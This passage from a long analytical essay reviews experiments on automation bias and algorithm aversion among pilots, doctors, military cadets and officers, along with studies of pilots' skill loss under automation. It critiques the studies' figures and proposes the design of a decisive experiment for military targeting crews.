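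Chanda and colleagues say that automation bias would have shown up as hardly any resistance to wrong advice, and that their doctors were more discriminating than that. This test is too strict, since a person can rely too much on a system without following it every time. But the doctors also made the opposite error, rejecting CORA's correction in 61 of the 171 decisions where they were wrong at first and CORA was right. They lost more right answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, mainly because CORA gave good advice more often. The rates of the two errors were almost the same, at about 36 per cent for ignoring good advice and 35 per cent for following bad advice. These results give some support to Shereshevsky's complaint that scholars overlook distrust of machines.

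### The flight experiments

Unlike most of the medical trials, the older flight experiments report omission and commission errors separately. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students do a simple flight task on a computer. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when passing certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail but said the gauges and the map were always right.

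The eight flights, each a little more than eight minutes long, included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, while the students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 per cent. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. These commission errors have no comparison group, because the students without the aid received no instructions to follow.

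These error rates are striking because checking took only a glance at a gauge that the students knew to be accurate. But students with the aid did better overall. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this and related experiments, they responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

The aid was right on 88 events and failed on 12. On average, the students made up for between five and six of those failures, but they got about five events wrong that the aid had gotten right. With the aid, they therefore did about as well as someone who simply obeyed it, and better than they did alone.

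By these figures, each failure lowered the students' accuracy about four times as much as each sound prompt raised it. If the students had behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would have done more harm than good once it failed in more than about one in five events. Real users would presumably trust a worse aid less, so the true threshold may be higher.

On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, and they underestimated its instructions by a similar margin. Yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who made more errors were more likely to say afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task. This correlation comes from a questionnaire, but it suggests that telling people a system's error rate may not be enough to make them check it.

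Students who take part for course credit may not try very hard, so professional pilots are a better test. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put pilots of aircraft with computerised displays through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known event in such trials, which occurred on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. While preparing for the flight, the pilots had been reminded that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway.

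The pilots knew the right procedure and did not follow it. In a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers contradict one possible defense of their decision, which is that obeying a doubtful alarm may be the safer gamble because an aircraft can usually fly with one engine off, while an ignored fire could destroy it.

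The false-fire test also had no comparison group. The closest comparison is a separate study, also described by Aviation Today, in which 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that were not there. A pilot might sincerely report having seen other signs of fire. This makes it hard to tell afterwards whether someone failed to look or looked and deferred to the machine. Operators of any kind may believe they made checks that never took place, so a log of which screens they opened would be better evidence than interviews about how thoroughly they check.

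### Junior and senior readers

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the usual source on how far expertise protects people from following wrong advice. It predates the trials with language models and used no real AI. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. For each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

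*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, sets out the results by experience:

| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well with good suggestions. When the suggestions were bad, the veterans were right more than twice as often as the novices, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

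As in the Pakistani trial, there was no unaided reading to compare with, and the right suggestions may have raised the scores of around 80 per cent. But the wrong suggestions probably caused most of the fall, since trained radiologists are unlikely to have got only a fifth or a quarter of the 12 images right on their own unless those images were unusually difficult. It is less clear how harmful the errors would have been, because a wrong rating on a graded scale may be only one step out.

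*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior medical trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists, and biased suggestions wiped out much of the benefit. The people who gain most from an aid therefore seem to be the easiest for it to mislead. An armed force that uses software to let junior staff do senior analysts' work would be relying on this group.

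Experience doesn't protect people against every kind of error, though. A later study by Mosier and others found experienced pilots more susceptible to omission errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that experience helps. A radiologist given a wrong suggestion can compare it with the image, and she can do this better if she has seen more images. When an aid gives no alert, nothing prompts a check, and pilots may stop checking after years of flights on which no alert meant no problem. Skill at judging suggestions also has to be kept up, and long use of an aid may erode it.

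### What makes wrong advice harder to reject

People make more errors when advice is hard to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they defer more as it becomes harder to corroborate an output independently. In the flight task, people also deferred when checking was easy, so providing a quick way to check does not guarantee that people will use it.

An explanation that comes from the same system as the advice isn't an independent check. In the research by Jabbour's team, biased models still lowered accuracy by about nine points when they came with explanations, compared with just over 11 without. CORA's citations referred to outside texts, but the program had picked them to go with its answer. A supporting image that targeting software attached to its own recommendation would raise the same problem.

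A system's good record also makes its errors harder to catch. Dratsch and colleagues assumed this when they showed participants ten correct suggestions first, but they had no comparison group that skipped those ten, so we can't tell from their study how much difference this made. The experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed provide better evidence because they compared steady with varying reliability.

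Of the conditions considered, workload has the least direct evidence in these studies. None of the medical trials varied how busy participants were. The flight task didn't test workload either, because students in both groups had to attend constantly to a joystick. If Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account is right, busier people should miss more of an aid's failures. Workload may affect responses to wrong instructions differently, because instructions interrupt the person and demand a response. A busy operator might obey to get back to work, or might ignore the aid altogether, as the plant operators in Bainbridge's paper sometimes did.

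Sharing the job with another person doesn't obviously help. Skitka repeated the flight task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, in which the second student helped to watch the instruments while also doing multiplication problems. Just over half the participants missed at least one of six unannounced events, and the average number missed was 1.85 whether students worked alone or in pairs. The students were strangers with a few minutes' training, and a practised crew with a clear division of labour might do better.

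A sense of personal responsibility may matter more. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel accountable, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and the reason may be that conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more.

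Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn against always blaming "over-reliance" when someone misses what an alerting system has missed. They argue that several mechanisms can cause these errors, and that training or new procedures will not address all of them. For example, a radiologist may search a whole image carefully and still judge an unmarked spot harmless, perhaps because the marks elsewhere have changed what looks suspicious to her. Telling her to trust the machine less would not obviously prevent this mistake.

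### Whether laboratory aids fail too often

A defender of these systems can object that nobody would buy an aid that was wrong as often as those in the experiments. The mammography suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases after the warm-up, and the Pakistani recommendations were wrong in half. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the mammography study's error rate as one reason not to apply that study's figures directly to practice.

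The objection is correct about total harm. An aid that is wrong in 50% of cases will lead to many more bad decisions per hundred patients than one that is wrong in 2%, even if doctors treat each error in the same way. The Pakistani trial therefore provides no estimate of how many patients a hospital would misdiagnose.

The dispute about automation bias is over how often people follow a recommendation when it is wrong. Participants in the laboratory studies would probably have followed a larger share of the wrong advice if the aids had failed less often, because frequent errors put people on their guard. A doctor who meets a third planted error within 75 minutes has already had two chances to become suspicious, while an analyst who meets the first error in months has had none. This effect depends on noticing the early errors, so it may not apply to a novice who accepted them all.

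Other features of the laboratory could raise the rate. Participants may not bother to check the advice because no patient will die, and researchers may plant errors that are more convincing than those a real system makes. In practice, doctors also gather information as they go, but most randomised tests of language models have given them a fixed written case, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out. It isn't possible to say whether these effects outweigh the effect of frequent failures.

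A little evidence comes from ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and gave patients unnecessary drugs for it in a tenth. The acceptance rate is far below the 65 per cent in the flight task, but high for a mistake that a trained person can often spot on the tracing.

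The rate at which people followed wrong advice ranged from about a quarter with the electrocardiograms to virtually 100 percent with the engine fire. These results count strongly against the idea that training makes people wary enough to be safe, and almost as strongly against the idea that review is always a formality. They don't establish that people defer more to machines than to human colleagues, because none of these experiments gave a comparison group the same wrong advice from a colleague.

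## Whether soldiers follow wrong advice

Two survey experiments on identifying aircraft varied whether the advice came from a person or a machine, which the experiments with pilots and doctors did not do. One of the two tested future army officers. Only a few other studies examine how soldiers respond to software, and most can't show whether soldiers notice its mistakes.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

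In a 2022 survey for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants learned to look at the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

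They then had seven or ten seconds for each of ten more pictures. The first five were easier, and in the last five something could completely hide one of the three features. After each answer, a "team member" usually offered its own identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described it either as extensively tested and trained for the job or as still in testing and training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

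Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a predicted 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They suggest that novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and well-informed people come closer to trusting it the right amount.

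The curve, though, counts every change of answer after AI advice, whether it corrected a mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. It therefore measures reliance, but not whether that reliance was excessive. A separate result comes closer to measuring error. Among people who had done badly in practice, only about half of the changes were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that knowing about AI helped the weaker participants judge when to follow its advice.

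Few participants were well informed about AI. About three-quarters scored below 0.31 on an index that ran to almost 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Most were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 right answers out of five during practice, when guessing would average 2.5. It is sensible for a person who is guessing to defer to a well-tested adviser, so it would be odd to call that automation bias.

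Participants showed no general preference for machines over people. They changed their answers most often for a human analyst with extensive testing and training. When the advisers were still in training, participants listened more to the AI than to the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even a half-finished algorithm to an analyst who is still learning. Skill also mattered, as it did among the radiologists. Participants who got every practice picture right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

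### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Horowitz and Kahn repeated the experiment with Laura Resnick Samotin at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny bonus on their course mark. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 participants from the 2022 data who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

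To look for automation bias, the researchers used only trials with AI advice on the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against visible features. They counted an error when a participant changed an answer to match wrong advice. The cadets did this in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it, the predicted error rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval about 4 to 12) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (about 15 to 21).

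The second pair of figures is about twice the first, mainly because the two pairs are shares of different totals. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, which makes 1,180 trials. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those trials should have included it, and the paper's total is 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, and the paper's total is 1,592. The lower rates therefore seem to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right and following it could not cause an error. The regression used only trials with wrong advice, so 8.3 and 18.2 per cent better describe how often people followed a wrong recommendation.

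Even these figures understate how often wrong advice led people to abandon a right answer, because some participants had already made the same mistake before the AI did and had nothing to change. During practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent. If they did equally well on the easier test pictures, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 200 of the cadets' trials and 410 of the civilians'. The last row of the table uses this assumption.

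| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changes to match wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Changes as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rough rate when the advice was wrong and the first answer right | 10% | 35% |

The correction makes the cadets look even better by comparison. At 10 per cent, they would also have followed wrong advice less often than any group of pilots or doctors discussed so far. The civilians' rate of 35 per cent happens to match that of the dermatologists who used CORA.

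But much of the gap may reflect how well each group could tell one aircraft from another, since the civilians were close to guessing and the cadets were not. The cadets still did better after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but those scores came from five pictures, which is a crude test of ability. The cadets' rate is also based on only 20 errors. A simple comparison of the groups puts the probability that chance would produce such a gap below one in a thousand, but it treats each trial as independent when several came from the same person. The regression allows for this, and its result is less decisive but still statistically significant.

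### The rate of algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues define algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice from the AI, and report almost identical rates for cadets (44.4 per cent) and civilians (45.1 per cent). They conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more open to good advice.

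The trial counts do not fit this definition. The AI should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the researchers count 229 trials as algorithm aversion. That would mean the cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. But the cadets identified most aircraft correctly on their own, so in most of the trials where the AI was right, it must have agreed with them. A cadet who answers "enemy" and keeps that answer after the AI gives the same one has not rejected its advice. The rate seems to include every trial in which a cadet kept an answer after correct advice, even if that answer was already right.

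Judging again by the practice scores, the AI corrected a cadet's mistake in only about 60 trials, and the cadet kept the wrong answer in roughly half of them. That would be about 30 cases of rejecting good advice and 20 of following bad advice, a far smaller imbalance than the published counts of 229 and 20 suggest. The same method suggests that civilians rejected about four-fifths of the AI's corrections. It also implies that they followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, which would be strange, so these estimates are too rough to rank the two groups. An analysis of only the trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant would settle this. Without one, the study gives little support to the claim that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms.

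### Why the cadets did better

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the researchers think this training, together with military education more generally, may explain the result, though they say they cannot prove it. Their regression gives some reason for doubt, because neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who followed wrong advice. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, more knowledgeable participants would probably have made fewer errors. However, the regression tested only for a straight-line relationship and might have missed one that rises and then falls, like the curve from 2022.

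The three years between the surveys are another possible explanation. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and by May 2025 many students had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is true, but participants also had to decide how far to trust an algorithm, and experience with chatbots could easily affect that decision. The civilian sample also came from nine countries, so a 2025 survey of civilian students at American universities would have been a much better comparison.

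The cadets may also have tried harder. Recognising enemy aircraft is closer to their future work than to that of most students. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and conscientious cadets may have been more likely to volunteer. The academy's theme that academic year was "The Human and the Machine", so they were familiar with the subject. They were more excited about AI than the civilians and also more worried about its dangers. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed.

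The adviser's credentials influenced the cadets. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had extensive testing and training, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Whether it was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5 and 6.1 per cent). The researchers interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. Relying on credentials was reasonable given what the cadets knew, but it didn't help them. An armed force that certifies a system and then fails to notice that the enemy has adapted could mislead careful officers in the same way.

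The similar rates for human and machine advice are evidence against the idea that soldiers defer more to software than to people. But these rates combine right and wrong advice, and the researchers' analysis of wrong advice excludes the human analyst. Cadets may still follow a colleague's mistakes more or less often than a machine's.

Participants always gave their own answer first, so the study could not measure omission errors. The order may also have reduced commission errors, because people who have committed to an answer have a view to defend. An analyst using Maven, by contrast, may see the yellow box around a lorry before forming any opinion of it. The cadets' low error rate is encouraging for young officers who make their own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, but it may not hold for people who start from that recommendation.

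### Israeli personnel and proposed strikes

The largest experiments with military personnel come from Israel. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 people. The researchers built a close copy of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested how it affected decisions to strike. This appears to be the study that Shereshevsky describes carrying out with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa, since the findings match.

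Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was especially clear when the expected harm to civilians was high, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers call their results strong evidence of algorithm aversion in the study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. They add that "explainable AI" features, which show part of the basis for a recommendation, led people to evaluate it more thoughtfully.

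According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, each proposed strike in the second experiment came with three pieces of source data. The commenter adds that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that summary is accurate, approval depended partly on who was deciding, whatever the quality of the intelligence.

Neither Shereshevsky nor the abstract mentions any recommendation that the researchers knew to be wrong. By their descriptions, the experiments measured willingness to strike, and it is hard to infer an error rate from that. Suppose officers review 100 proposed strikes from human analysts and 100 from software, and 70 in each group are justified. They approve 95 of the analysts' proposals and 90 of the software's. They are warier of the software, but they still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes on its recommendation.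 Officers can therefore approve the software's proposals less often and still rubber-stamp many of them, provided they rubber-stamp their colleagues' proposals even more.

The finding doesn't establish algorithm aversion in the strict sense either, which requires that the software was at least as reliable as the analysts. If the officers had approved 80 of the analysts' proposals and only the 70 justified ones from the software, their extra caution would have been good judgement. Researchers would need to know which proposals were sound to tell whether the officers were prejudiced against the software.

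The effect of detailed information is ambiguous for the same reason. The details may have helped participants recognise good recommendations, but they may also have made every recommendation more persuasive, including bad ones, as CORA's citations sometimes did.

Shereshevsky's results count against the strong claim that military personnel will accept a strike because a machine proposed it. They are also the best evidence that expected civilian deaths make people hesitate specifically over a machine's proposal. One of Schneier's readers asked whether people might behave differently when they know that researchers are watching, and contrasted the findings with reports from Gaza of approvals in as little as 20 seconds. Both the findings and the reports could be accurate, since an officer who hesitates over one proposal in an experiment may stop hesitating after the first hundred in a night.

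### Software that points things out

Some aids only draw a soldier's attention to something, without proposing a strike. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied this kind of tool for the Australian Army's research centre in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Their example is software that quickly picks out weapons, camouflage or military vehicles in a camera feed. After a pilot study, the team ran a more tightly controlled choice experiment, a method for inferring what influences people from their choices across a series of scenarios, and then an open-ended questionnaire.

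Dobos and colleagues asked what difference, if any, such software would make to soldiers' decisions. Whether soldiers follow wrong advice is a narrower question, and comparing average choices with and without the AI could not answer it. If the averages were the same, participants might have ignored the AI, or its advice might have added nothing to what they could already see. The AI might also have helped some participants and misled others, with little effect on the average. Soldiers who ignore such software avoid automation bias but get no benefit from it.

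### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed a more senior group, officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military draws its generals and admirals from this group. The officers each read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war against a well-matched enemy and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the rating.

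Civilian casualties affected the officers' trust most. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of casualties. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control between people and software, and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Regulation raised trust, but trust varied little with where the technology operated (on the ground, in the air or in space) or which other countries had adopted it.

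These are sensible preferences, and Lushenko says they contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The survey is poor evidence against those claims, because respondents had no advice to follow, right or wrong. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine also gave sensible answers in their questionnaire.

The descriptions also told the officers the technology's outcomes, such as how many civilians it killed and how many soldiers it saved, which they could not know when making a real decision. It is easier to distrust a system after learning that it killed 2,000 civilians than to doubt its recommendation beforehand. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the stress or lack of sleep of a crisis.

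The officers' answers may matter more for which systems they would buy and authorise than for how they would operate them. A general who insists on high precision and human control could prevent some errors before any operator sees them. Lushenko also cites research by Macdonald and Schneider, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. That fits the Israeli finding that people become warier of machines as the stakes rise, although it too concerns preferences rather than the ability to spot errors.

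### What a decisive experiment would need

Mary Cummings wrote about automation bias in time-critical decision-support systems as early as 2004, and she studied operators redirecting missiles in flight. This task is a better research model than sorting pictures of aircraft because the operator has little time and several options, and experimenters can set up the problem so that they know which choice is right.

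A decisive experiment should test crews who do the job for a living. Cadets have never run a targeting cell, and war college students may no longer operate the systems themselves. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, mid-career officers and other branches. They also suggest testing teams, since a unit's procedures may call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants. The crews should work in their normal roles, with an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each seeing the information they usually would.

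A realistic error rate is difficult to use in a short survey. If a system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and each participant sees ten recommendations, only about one participant in five will see an error. This is a good practical reason to make half the advice wrong, but doing so also gives participants many chances to become suspicious. The alternative is a much longer experiment. To distinguish reliably between crews who follow 8 per cent of wrong recommendations and crews who follow 18 per cent, researchers would need roughly 175 wrong recommendations in each group. At a 2 per cent error rate, that means about 8,750 recommendations per group. Twenty analysts each reviewing 100 a day could review that many within a week. Researchers would need more than this because one analyst's decisions tend to resemble each other, but a military exercise could provide enough.

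The experiment should still run for several weeks. If the attention account is right, crews will check carefully at first and relax as the system builds a good record, so the researchers should plant similar errors early and late. They would also need to leave some real targets unflagged to measure omission errors. They could use old target folders, provided that later evidence has established what each site was, and add decoys like those an enemy might use.

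An experiment should compare three groups of crews. One would work without recommendations, one would get them from the software, and one would get the same recommendations, mistakes included, from what they believe is a human analyst. Without the first group, researchers can't tell whether the software prevents more errors than it causes. Comparing the second and third would finally show whether people defer to machines more than to colleagues.

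Time pressure should vary within each group. Some crews might have ten minutes per target and others one, with different numbers of reviewers. If errors rose sharply only when time was short, that would favour the organisational view, because commanders could prevent many of them by adding staff or accepting fewer targets. If crews with plenty of time still missed errors they had the evidence to catch, the rubber-stamp view would look much stronger.

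Researchers should record which images and documents each person opened, because people sometimes remember checks they never made. They should also test every crew member without the software before and after the experiment. A few weeks may be too short for much skill to fade, but a drop in the crews' unaided scores would be the first direct sign of skill loss in a targeting cell.

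## Whether pilots and doctors lose skill after long use

No published study has tested a targeting cell's unaided skill before and after it began using algorithmic recommendations. The closest evidence comes from airline pilots, who have flown with heavy automation for decades, and from doctors who began using AI a few years ago to look for growths in the bowel.

### A lapse or a lost ability

Most experiments on automation bias test people while the aid is on, so they can't show whether people have lost skill. Someone who does badly with the aid on may have stopped paying attention but still be able to work without it.

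In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Newer equipment uses AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. The conference abstract *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports that doctors using AI at a Montreal hospital had a rate of about 50 per cent in their first three examinations of the day and about 40 per cent in later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at around 40 per cent all day. The doctors had apparently tired of the alerts and lost the benefit of the aid, but they had not become worse at finding adenomas on their own.

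A doctor who has got used to the aid's markings may search less carefully when it is switched off, even though she could still search well if she tried. Her patients that day are no better off than if she had lost the skill. But a reminder or a week without the aid might be enough to restore her performance, whereas a doctor who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs retraining. To tell the two apart, researchers have to switch the aid off, make sure people are trying, and see how quickly their performance recovers.

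### Steering and thinking

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. All 16 said they had plenty of early training in flying on basic instruments, but only two said they still sometimes practised it with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off.

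Without these two aids, the pilots still steered fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed from the assigned course in 1 of 48 cases, from the assigned speed in 7 and from the assigned altitude in 5. With everything switched on, they strayed in 0, 4 and 1 cases, but with so few pilots the difference could easily be chance. Oddly, the pilots did worst with partial automation. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with both off.

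The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer. They used radio beacons and a published chart, which none of them had practised recently. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it. But four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart, seven misplaced the point where they should abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

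Casner's team also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, then gave each one three faulty readings. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
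| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many did not work out what it meant in time. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, although the cockpit had other altimeters that worked. When the airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots set off the stick shaker, which rattles the controls when the aircraft is close to a stall (a loss of lift from the wings). Half the pilots had no more than two of these warnings, but the others had between four and 13. Pilots who said they sometimes practised interpreting puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

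These results fit the idea of deskilling but do not prove it, because nobody had tested the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft. The only evidence of a decline is the pilots' recollection of good early training. Casner and colleagues also draw on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The trainees could still handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position. That experiment measured the loss from not flying at all, whereas an airline pilot who watches a computer navigate still gets some practice, provided he follows what it is doing.

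Many pilots may not be following the flight while the computer navigates. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked Casner's pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. They said they were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when the flight computer was navigating, and 5 per cent when it was not. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, more often (0.76).

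Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that daydreaming while the computer works makes pilots slowly lose the skill, because they stop rehearsing the task in their heads. But a correlation among 16 people can't rule out that some pilots are more distractible and would have made more errors in the simulator even if their skills had not faded.

### Precise flying also gets rusty

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand using basic instruments. They compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. The long-haul pilots flew less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

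Both fleets fly highly automated aircraft, but long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, so they get few landings of any kind. The comparison therefore shows the effect of too little practice. Automation is only one of the reasons for that, although the paper's subtitle attributes the difference to it. The two fleets also have different pilots, and those who end up on long-haul fleets may differ in other ways.

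Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. Their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's licence. This seems to conflict with Casner's finding that hand-flying was mostly intact, but Casner's team counted an altitude error only when it exceeded 300 feet, and a rusty pilot could stay within that limit and still fail a licence test. Gillen's study also has a rough baseline that Casner's lacks, because anyone who holds the licence must once have met its standard.

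Gillen's pilots also believed they were still highly skilled. That may be the more worrying result for anyone planning to monitor skill loss by asking people whether they feel out of practice.

Even pilots who know they need practice may avoid it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article in the aviation training press, reports that some leave the autopilot on because they fear that a clumsy manual approach will trigger an alert in the airline's flight data monitoring. It also reports that at one large airline, 30 per cent of pilots made excessive, repeated rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Such movements are a sign of poor handling, but the figure doesn't show whether the same pilots used to do better.

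In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration said an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and it encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency still had no sufficient process for assessing pilots' manual flying skills. Without regular tests, it is hard to measure how quickly those skills fade.

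### Air France 447

People who worry about pilots' skills often point to Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the French investigators, the BEA, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although the probes had been blocked for only about a minute.

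The accident resembles Casner's third fault, in which all the airspeed readings were wrong. In both cases the main difficulty was working out what the aircraft was doing. The accident also fits Bainbridge's warning about operators who have to take over suddenly.

But the BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They could not have lost a skill they never had, so in that respect they were more like the recruit who never learned to spot a decoy than the veteran who has forgotten how.

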